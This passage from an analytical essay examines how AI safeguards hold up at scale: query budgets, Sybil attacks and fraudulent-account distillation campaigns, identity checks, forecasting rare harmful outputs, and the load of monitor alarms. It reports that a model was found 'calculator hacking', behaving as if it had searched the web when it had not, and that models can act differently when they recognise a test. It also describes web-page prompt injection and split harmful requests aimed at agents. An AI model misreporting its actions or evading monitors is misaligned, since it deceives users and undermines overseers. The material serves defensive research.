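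In the commissioned test, Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have tuned its defences to them. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to the models under test but had never been adapted to those models or to auto mode. A real attacker can install Claude Code, watch how it responds and adjust the attack before using it on anyone.

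The test is also a poor measure of how much protection auto mode itself added. Without auto mode or other added safeguards, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so there was almost nothing left for the classifier to stop. A harder set of attacks would have measured the added protection better.

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. In its announcement, Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Rehberger advises running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it, which limits the damage even when an attack succeeds.

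After the classifier blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval if the agent cannot make progress. This prevents a long series of attempts to probe the classifier, but the user may be a weaker check. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less careful as requests accumulated, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

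## Can a service tell which queries come from the same person?

Claude Code's limit of 20 blocked actions applies to a single session. To limit what someone can attempt or learn in total, a service needs to keep one count across all of that person's sessions and accounts. The operator therefore has to decide whether a query budget covers an account, a person, a group or the whole service, and the guarantee depends on that choice.

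### Who owns the budget

The earlier budget of 10,000 queries keeps the total risk to 1% when one query in a million fails. The table shows the effect of that limit for each owner, assuming failures are independent.

| Owner of the 10,000 queries | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Account | Someone with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of at least one failure |
| Person | Twenty people working together have an 18% chance |
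| Group | The service may not know who belongs to the group |
| Whole service | At ChatGPT's volume, users would exhaust the budget in about a third of a second |

A per-person limit also does little to control total failures across the service. If a million people used up their budgets, the operator would expect 10,000 failures. When the concern is dangerous knowledge, the budget naturally belongs to the group, because leakage adds up across answers regardless of who asked.

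One user can also exhaust a shared budget on purpose. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, 2025) studies this problem in a proposed web standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to purchases. All websites that query a device draw on the same privacy budget, so an attacker who registers many domains could use it up and leave honest advertisers without answers. Big Bird gives sites quotas and caps how many quotas a single user action can activate, so the damage depends on how many real user actions the attacker can attract, not on how many domains the attacker owns. An AI service has no obvious equivalent, because a program can send queries without any user action.

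### One party with many identities

A Sybil attack is the use of many false identities by one party. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), analysed it for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work or storage with no one in charge. Without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, one party can pose as several, except under conditions that large networks cannot meet in practice.

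Without an authority, a network can require each newcomer to prove that it has some scarce resource, for example by solving a computational puzzle. Douceur proved that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present at least ρ identities. If an old phone must be able to pass the test, a machine 1,000 times as powerful can pass as 1,000 phones. This limit holds only if the network tests everyone at once. Otherwise, the machine can solve puzzles one after another and collect an unlimited number of identities. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help much either, because if q members must approve a newcomer, a party that controls q identities can admit as many more as it wants.

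An AI company is in a better position than a peer-to-peer network because it controls registration and can act as the authority. But it usually sees only email addresses, payment details and network addresses, and one party can obtain many of each. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive for a large system. The authority must also find and cancel stolen identities.

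### Splitting one user and merging several

When a service links queries to people, it may split one person into several apparent users or merge several people into one. Suppose a filter flags 1% of ordinary queries and 10% of an attacker's, as in the earlier batch-monitoring example, but the service now bans any apparent user with at least ten flags in a week. Each person sends 200 queries a week.

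| Who is sending the queries | What the service sees | Chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker | One user | 99.6% |
| One attacker | Five users with 40 queries each | 0.5% for each account |
| One ordinary person | One user | 1 in 25,000 |
| Five ordinary people | One user | 54% |

Changing the threshold cannot correct both errors. With a threshold of 25 flags, the five merged strangers would again face about a 1 in 25,000 risk of a ban, but an attacker using a single account would have only about a 15% chance of being banned.

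A service can mistake several people for one even when nobody is trying to deceive it, for instance when people in one office share a network address. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when a service cannot link identities and attackers can retry, no rule based on requests alone can stop the attackers while rarely blocking harmless users. A service therefore needs other evidence of who is asking, or a way to make it hard to create new identities and retry.

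### Fraudulent accounts in 2026

The best public figures on large networks of accounts come from campaigns to copy AI models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, often larger, model. Distillation is a standard technique, but Anthropic forbids competitors to use its Claude models this way and does not offer commercial access in China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

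The reported numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million answers (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, put Alibaba's total between May and July at over 151 million exchanges. It also gave enough detail about four operations to estimate how heavily they used each account.

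| Operation | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | about 850 |
| Zhipu, extracting Claude's reasoning | 273 | about 770,000 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

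The averages assume that the operators used all their accounts throughout. A limit of 100 queries a day would have slowed the first two operations, but the other two averaged far below it. Many ordinary customers send more than six requests a day.

Bans did not stop Alibaba at first either. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same resellers. In February, Anthropic described one reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Both linkage errors then occur together, because each company's queries are spread over many accounts and each account may carry queries from several parties.

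These counts come only from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when the article was published. But US agencies have made similar accusations. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They described a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations", premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and systems that automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one. A White House memo in April, quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

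The campaigns show that a well-funded group can obtain thousands of accounts. Their goal was to copy general skills such as coding and reasoning, so they are not evidence of how often people use many accounts to get around safeguards against weapons or cyber misuse. Anthropic recognised the campaigns partly because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts. A small search for a jailbreak may be harder to detect, since it might involve only a few hundred queries from ten accounts.

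### Checking identities

An identity check comes closest to Douceur's trusted authority. According to its September report, Anthropic can require this check when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that users may have to provide a live selfie and a passport, driver's licence or national identity card. Student cards and employee badges do not count. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that OpenAI may also ask for government identification and cannot make exceptions.

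Such checks exclude people who lack valid documents, and they can also exclude people who have them. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists blurry photographs, expired documents and technical faults among the reasons a check can fail, although users can try again. If 1% of ten million honest users never got through, 100,000 people would lose access.

Identity checks also reduce privacy. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says that an outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not copy the images or train models on them. But the earlier page says Anthropic may have to disclose verification data in response to valid legal process. Someone asking about an illness or criticising a government may reasonably not want such a record to exist.

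Checking identity only for suspicious accounts spares most users the check, but the service must first notice those accounts, and one that sends six requests a day may not stand out. Even a perfect check identifies individuals, not groups, so a company with 1,000 willing employees could honestly pass 1,000 checks. Criminals can also take over accounts that have already passed. Anthropic reports that resellers often use legitimate customers' stolen credentials.

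Privacy-preserving credentials might reduce some of these drawbacks. A trusted body could confirm to the AI company that an applicant has not registered before, without revealing the applicant's name. Sun and colleagues list such credentials as a possible remedy, but caution that every remedy they list makes the service harder to access and that attackers may evade them all.

### Charging for new accounts

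A fee has one advantage over the puzzles that Douceur analysed, because money spent on one account can't be spent on another, whereas a computer that has solved one puzzle can go on to solve the next.

The fee would have to be high to deter a determined attacker. In the earlier example of a ban at the tenth flag, each account gave the attacker a 9.5% chance of success, so the attacker would need about 10.5 accounts on average, which would cost about $53 at $5 each. To raise the average cost to $10,000, the service would have to charge about $950 per account, which most honest users would not pay. A deposit that customers get back after a period of good behaviour would be fairer, but it would still exclude people who could not spare the money, and an innocent customer would lose the deposit after a false alarm.

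Rich attackers can afford a fee for each account. At $5 each, the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February would have cost $120,000, a small sum for a company that trains large models. Anthropic says that resellers avoid paying by using stolen credit cards. A higher fee then mainly harms the cards' owners until the bank or the service notices.

### Approving customers in advance

A company can reserve its riskiest models for vetted customers and give each customer's organisation one budget. The company then doesn't have to detect hidden links among millions of anonymous accounts, because each organisation has to control who uses its access. In September, Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was available to the public. This is encouraging but weak evidence that vetting works, since companies trying to distil models could get much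 of what they wanted from the publicly available Opus models.

Anthropic's report also discusses biology, where the same information can help both a vaccine researcher and someone developing a weapon. It concludes that safe access will require filters for the most dangerous content and trusted access programmes for legitimate users, and that the company will need evidence about users' accounts and institutions. A university laboratory can supply that evidence more easily than an independent researcher or a small company in a country the provider knows little about. Vetting could therefore concentrate the benefits of the strongest models among established institutions, even if reviewers judge every application carefully.

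### Grouping accounts by behaviour

Services can also look for accounts that behave alike. In the February campaigns, Anthropic linked accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together instead of banning them one at a time. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend combining evidence from model developers, cloud providers and resellers, because a single company may not see the whole campaign.

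This inconveniences honest users less than a universal identity check, but they may not know it is happening or how to challenge a mistake. It also requires the company to keep records. Anthropic says some state-linked researchers evaded its controls partly by abusing agreements under which it does not keep customers' data. Ending those agreements would help investigators, but it would also take them away from hospitals, law firms and other customers with good reasons to want them. Sharing records between companies would further reduce users' privacy.

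A service that compares every account with every other can make many false links even if its error rate is low. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so wrongly linking one pair in a million produces 500,000 false links, and each account is in one of them on average. If the service then treats every chain of linked accounts as one person, it could merge large numbers of strangers. A safer service would use a link as a reason to investigate, or require several independent signs before combining two accounts' budgets. But stricter rules take longer to satisfy, and an attacker may exceed the budget in the meantime. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but only after MiniMax had begun collecting answers.

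### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures can impose a query limit on an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The copy works without an account or any contact with the developer, so the developer cannot count or refuse queries. If the software included a counter, users could remove it or start again with a fresh copy. A licence could cap queries at 10,000, but the developer could not reliably detect a breach.

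A company that hosts an open-weight model can limit its own customers, but a banned customer can download the model and continue elsewhere. Only time and computing costs then limit the number of attempts. If an answer costs a hundredth of a cent to generate and one attempt in a million succeeds, an attacker would spend $100 per success on average. Users can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals, so the success rate the developer measured may no longer apply. An open-weight model's guarantee therefore has to hold for unlimited queries and modified copies, which in practice means the model must lack the dangerous ability.

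Running a model privately lets honest users keep their documents and questions to themselves. But it also makes a closed service's query budget less effective, since limiting access to an answer does little if people can get the same one from a freely available model. Failing to link queries from the same source can make this worse, because a company that evades a service's query limits could distil its model and release a copy that has no such limits. Anthropic argues that models made by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original safeguards, and that releasing them openly would spread their abilities beyond any government's control.

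## Does ordinary use at large volume weaken a guarantee?

Query limits and identity checks are meant for people who set out to misuse a model, but ordinary users together send so many messages that rare failures can occur in normal use too. More traffic brings more failures without changing the failure rate, so a guarantee about the rate still holds, but a promise that a certain failure will never happen becomes harder to keep.

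*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test with one answer per request can miss. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. They recorded the answer each model gave when it always chose its most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers to every request. The table gives results for four of the models.

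| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% of requests | 74.0% of requests |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In ordinary use, 10,000 different users might each ask the same question once, though no single user would ask it that often. Some of the increase may come from the automatic judge that labelled the answers, since its errors add up over so many tries.

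### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

Developers cannot test a model on billions of queries before releasing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can reveal that a query is risky even if every answer in the test was safe.

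For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they define

worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. It extends the earlier formula to queries with different failure rates. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the worst-query risk is 0.001% but the aggregate risk is 63%.

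Both risks depend heavily on the few most dangerous queries, which a small test may not contain. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

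They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed. This gives the forecast of worst-query risk for n queries. To forecast aggregate risk, they draw n probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary queries and the fitted line for rarer, more dangerous ones.

The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth most dangerous query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and the most dangerous has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds. If the line passes through both points, the forecast is as follows.

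| Rarity of the query | Logarithm of p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (test) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (test) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1.7% |

A test with one answer per query would probably find no failures here. But according to the forecast, 100,000 queries are likely to include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

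Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. The method used 100, 500 or 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst-query risk for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared it with a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ten.

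The forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true risk 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, against 2.4 for the baseline. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first figure, those outside the one-order range were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

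Those queries were attempts at misuse, though they did not adapt to the model's answers. In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The method had less of an advantage, with errors of 14 points compared with 18, when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

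Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer in most of their misuse experiments, because they could calculate it without drawing samples. This misses answers that give the same information in different words. Angell and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the difference. If an answer is 100 times as likely from the copy as from the original, it counts as one hundredth of an answer. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

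### When real queries differ from test queries

The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool and left open how well the method would work if users changed what they asked.

Forecasts can be too low even when test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations with moderation labels. They drew both sets of prompts at random from those labeled toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true figure was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast.

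One explanation is that a small test can miss an entire kind of prompt. In an artificial game that Schwarzer and Niekum built, 0.32% of the prompts were especially dangerous. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Extending a line through the test scores can't reveal a danger that the test did not include. The WildChat test also used only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, which made it a harder trial. With 5,000 test prompts and other measures, such as the length or toxicity of a reply, the average forecast was more often too high than too low.

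Forecast errors grow when deployment prompts differ from test prompts. When Schwarzer and Niekum tested the game only on its mildest prompts and forecast the results for the others, the squared error rose about 4.5-fold. To reduce the error, they train the model itself until its riskiest scores follow the line. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the game and, with a gentler form of training, about threefold on the toxic prompts. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters.

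Small differences in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. A random 30% of all the rewordings gave a good forecast of the worst risk in the other 70%. A developer who tests only one wording of each request has no sample from which to make this forecast.

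OpenAI has compared forecasts of model misbehaviour with real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they measured how often each kind occurred. This method estimates average rates and does not extrapolate to the most dangerous queries, but it tests whether past queries are a good guide to future ones.

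The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Over a billion replies, the forecast would mean 17,000 cases, while the real rate would mean 352,000.

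Changes in what users asked caused little of this error. When Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of using conversations from the previous release, the largest error was about 2.5-fold. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how the model's tools behaved. The shared-distribution assumption therefore seems reasonable for successive versions of the same chatbot, but this result gives little evidence that it holds for a model whose new abilities attract new uses. Overall, assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release worked about as well as the simulation, though the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

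Using real conversations also helps because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the material from standard tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

A simulation will still probably miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest including a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting for it, but this could still miss failures that arise only from new kinds of use.

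### How long a prompt stays safe

Developers can also ask how many answers a prompt is likely to produce before one is unsafe. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, call this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T. If each answer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, T averages 1,000. But the first unsafe answer often comes much sooner, with about a 10% chance that it appears in the first 105 answers.

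Their method gives each prompt X a lower bound L(X) such that, across new prompts,

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 90%

apart from a small allowance for the limited data. The difficulty is that testers may have to stop sampling a prompt before it produces anything unsafe. The method deals with this in four steps:

1. Testers draw many answers to a set of training prompts and train a program to predict T from the wording of a prompt.
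2. They take a separate set of prompts and decide how many answers to draw for each, using only the predictions. They draw none for some of the prompts that would need many answers, and give more weight to similar prompts that they do sample.
3. They measure how often an unsafe answer arrives before the predicted bound, and adjust the bounds until this happens at most 10% of the time.
4. For a new prompt, the program gives a bound without drawing any answers from the language model.

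Davidov and colleagues tested this by giving a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, the opening halves of 99,442 sentences to complete. They generated about 30 million completions and used an automatic classifier to identify the toxic ones. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every sampling budget they tried. With more samples, the bounds became higher and therefore more useful.

Davidov and colleagues suggest using such bounds to set usage limits. The bounds remain valid when one answer to a prompt affects the next, but only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones. The 90% is an average over all prompts. If a service let users draw answers up to the bound on each of 1,000 prompts, about 100 prompts could produce something unsafe before the bound was reached, and all 100 might concern the same subject. A service therefore can't pick out the prompts with the highest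 bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds will hold.

### When alarms outnumber reviewers

A monitor can catch some of the failures that testing misses, but at large volumes even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it catches 950 harmful messages, misses 50 and raises about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

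If people review every alarm and each review takes two minutes, one reviewer can handle 240 alarms in an eight-hour day, so the service needs about 4,200 reviewers. Automatically blocking every flagged message would require no reviewers but would interrupt a million harmless exchanges a day.

The next table shows what happens if the service can review only 10,000 alarms a day and picks them at random. The monitor is equally accurate in every row.

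| Messages a day | Harmful messages | Alarms | Share of alarms reviewed | Harmful messages that reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 10,000 | nearly all | 9.5 |
| 100 million | 100 | 100,000 | 10% | 9.5 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million | 1% | 9.5 |

Reviewers find 95% of the harmful messages when the total volume is 10 million, but less than 1% when it is a billion. A guarantee that depends on human review therefore weakens as volume grows, even if the monitor's error rates stay the same.

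To stay within 10,000 alarms a day at the highest volume, the service would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.001%, which would usually mean missing more harmful messages. It could also run a second, more expensive check on the flagged messages. If this check kept 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would receive about 10,900 alarms a day, about one in 12 of them real. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Combining flags by account or batch, as described earlier, can also increase the share of alarms that are real.

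*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors by how much misuse they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate. It avoids scores that depend on the proportion of alarms that are real, because harmful cases are far more common in a benchmark than in actual use. Its October benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and in others, a tool returns text with planted instructions.

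The table shows results for monitors based on Gemma 4, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts. A catch counts as timely if the first flag comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task. The researchers chose the best threshold for each figure separately.

| What the monitor judges | Split requests: caught | Split requests: timely | Planted instructions: caught | Planted instructions: timely |
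|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | – | – |
| Agent's latest action, in context | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Passages picked out by an earlier step | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The dashes mark a monitor that could not meet the 10% limit. On planted instructions, it gave 63% of harmless transcripts the highest possible suspicion score, so any threshold that flagged anything flagged at least that share. On split requests, most of the badly timed flags came too early, often while the agent was taking preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag might still prevent an attack, but it interrupts work that may turn out to be innocent.

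These catch rates were measured at a false-alarm rate of 10%, so they do not show how the monitors would perform at the 0.1% rate in the billion-message example. At 10%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would get 10 million false alarms. The benchmark is also too small to confirm a rate of 0.1%. It has only 583 harmless transcripts to compare with the split requests, so by the rule of three, even a monitor that flagged none of them could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5%.

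Refusals would add to the reviewers' work. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts. The rates in real use could be quite different, because language models wrote nearly all of the benchmark's text and the main tests did not include attackers trying to evade the monitor.

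### Checking a monitor again and again

An operator also needs to check that the monitor still works. For example, the operator could send it 1,000 known attacks every week and test whether the miss rate has risen above its normal 5%. A statistical test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the miss rate hasn't changed. Over 52 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%, and the operator should expect two or three. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may be slow to respond to a real one.

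One remedy is alpha spending, in which the operator divides alpha, the total chance of a false alarm they will accept, among the planned tests. With a total of 5% split equally among 52 weekly tests, each test gets a level of about 0.096%. By the union bound, the chance of a false alarm over the year is then at most 5%. The operator could also give a larger share to tests in the weeks after a major update. Medical researchers face the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by Pocock on methods for such trials.

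The stricter level makes the operator slower to detect a real increase in the miss rate. At the 5% level, the operator would act if the monitor missed at least 63 of the 1,000 attacks, while at 0.096% the threshold would be 74. If the true miss rate rose from 5% to 7%, using the stricter level would reduce the chance of noticing in any given week from about 82% to 33% and lengthen the average wait from just over one week to about three.

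Alpha spending also requires a plan for dividing the total. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that an ordinary test fixes the sample size in advance, so checking the data early invalidates the result. Anytime-valid tests let the operator check the data after every observation and stop at any point. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines the goal as a limit, alpha, on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

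Such a test keeps a running score, which starts at 1. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10%, the operator updates the score after each known attack:

- if the monitor misses the attack, multiply the score by 10%/5%, or 2
- if the monitor catches it, multiply the score by 90%/95%, or about 0.947

If the miss rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, which is 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 1/alpha is at most alpha. For an alpha of 5%, the operator raises the alarm at a score of 20. Five misses in a row at the start would take the score to 32. If the miss rate had doubled to 10%, the alarm would come after roughly 150 attacks on average.

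This score is poor at detecting smaller changes. At a miss rate of 7%, it would tend to shrink and might never reach 20. The operator can instead run several scores, each designed for a different miss rate, and raise the alarm when their average reaches 20. The 5% limit still holds for the average. The attacks also do not have to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that a test of this type controls false alarms as long as the chance of a failure, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the normal rate.

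The same approach can limit false alarms within a conversation. A monitor that checks 50 messages, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate on each, would flag about 4.9% of harmless conversations if its errors were independent. *E-valuator* (2025) applies an anytime-valid test to the scores an AI agent receives after each step. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the test compares how likely those scores would be in failed and in successful runs, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/alpha. This limits the false-alarm rate for each run to alpha, but the total number of false alarms still grows with the number of runs.

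All these tests depend on a correct description of normal behaviour. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that on real streams of forecasts, detectors designed to limit false alarms went off in 135 of 135 runs, at every threshold tested. The data did not meet the assumptions behind the guarantee, so a different detector would not have helped. AI services may face similar difficulties. In OpenAI's data, the rates of most kinds of misbehaviour varied from week to week within a release, often by more than they changed between releases. An operator who treated one week's rate as normal could therefore get alarms from ordinary variation. Before relying on the alarm, the operator could test it on data from a period with no known problems to see how often this happens.

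## How to set a query budget

No published standard covers budgets for refusals, leaked information, test scores and monitors together. The procedure below combines methods that researchers developed separately for each.

1. Name the failure precisely enough to count it. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer whose experts write requests that represent one route to harm. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.
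2. Choose the total risk to tolerate and the period it covers. A 5% risk per month is a much weaker promise than a 5% risk per year.
3. Choose the budget's owner, such as an account, a person, a group or the whole service.
4. Estimate the cost of one query, meaning how much of the total risk it uses up.
5. Choose a rule for stopping that takes effect before the budget runs out.
6. Say what renews the budget, and what the operator must test before the count starts again.

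If each customer has a separate budget, the guarantee can fail even if customers never share what they learn. Tholoniat proved this for privacy systems in which new data keeps arriving. Suppose one website's answers influence which advertisement a person sees next. The person's response becomes new data, and a second website that queries it indirectly learns something about the first website's answers. In the worst case, what one customer learns grows in proportion to the number of customers. Adding a shared limit to the separate budgets can also break the guarantee, because whether one customer gets an answer then depends on what the others have asked. The draft web standard for measuring advertisements now records both problems.

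A query budget can be set in hours of attacker effort instead of probability. Clymer and colleagues measure the hours an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. Their testers keep working when a real user would have been banned, but the developer adds time to their total for each ban. A separate team determines how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get round the identity check and open a new account. If a jailbreak takes ten hours of work and triggers five bans, and each ban adds four hours, the total is 30 hours.

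The stopping rule has to leave the developer time to act. In the same safety case, the developer keeps testing after release, forecasts the risk a month ahead, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the forecast passes the limit. The month is a placeholder for however long a real developer would need. If the limit is 5% and the risk is rising by one percentage point a month, the developer has to act at 4%.

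### How the costs add up

| Guarantee | Cost of one query | How costs accumulate | What renews the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Chance of a harmful answer | At most the sum of the chances | A patch, followed by a new test |
| Limit on leaked information | Amount the answer can reveal | The sum, or less under advanced composition; related answers can add more | Nothing, for a fact already disclosed |
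| Test score | Information about the hidden test | The test set must grow with the logarithm of the number of possible answer histories | New test data |
| Monitor with human review | Reviewer time for each alarm | In proportion to traffic | Each day's reviewer hours, less the backlog |

### A refusal budget

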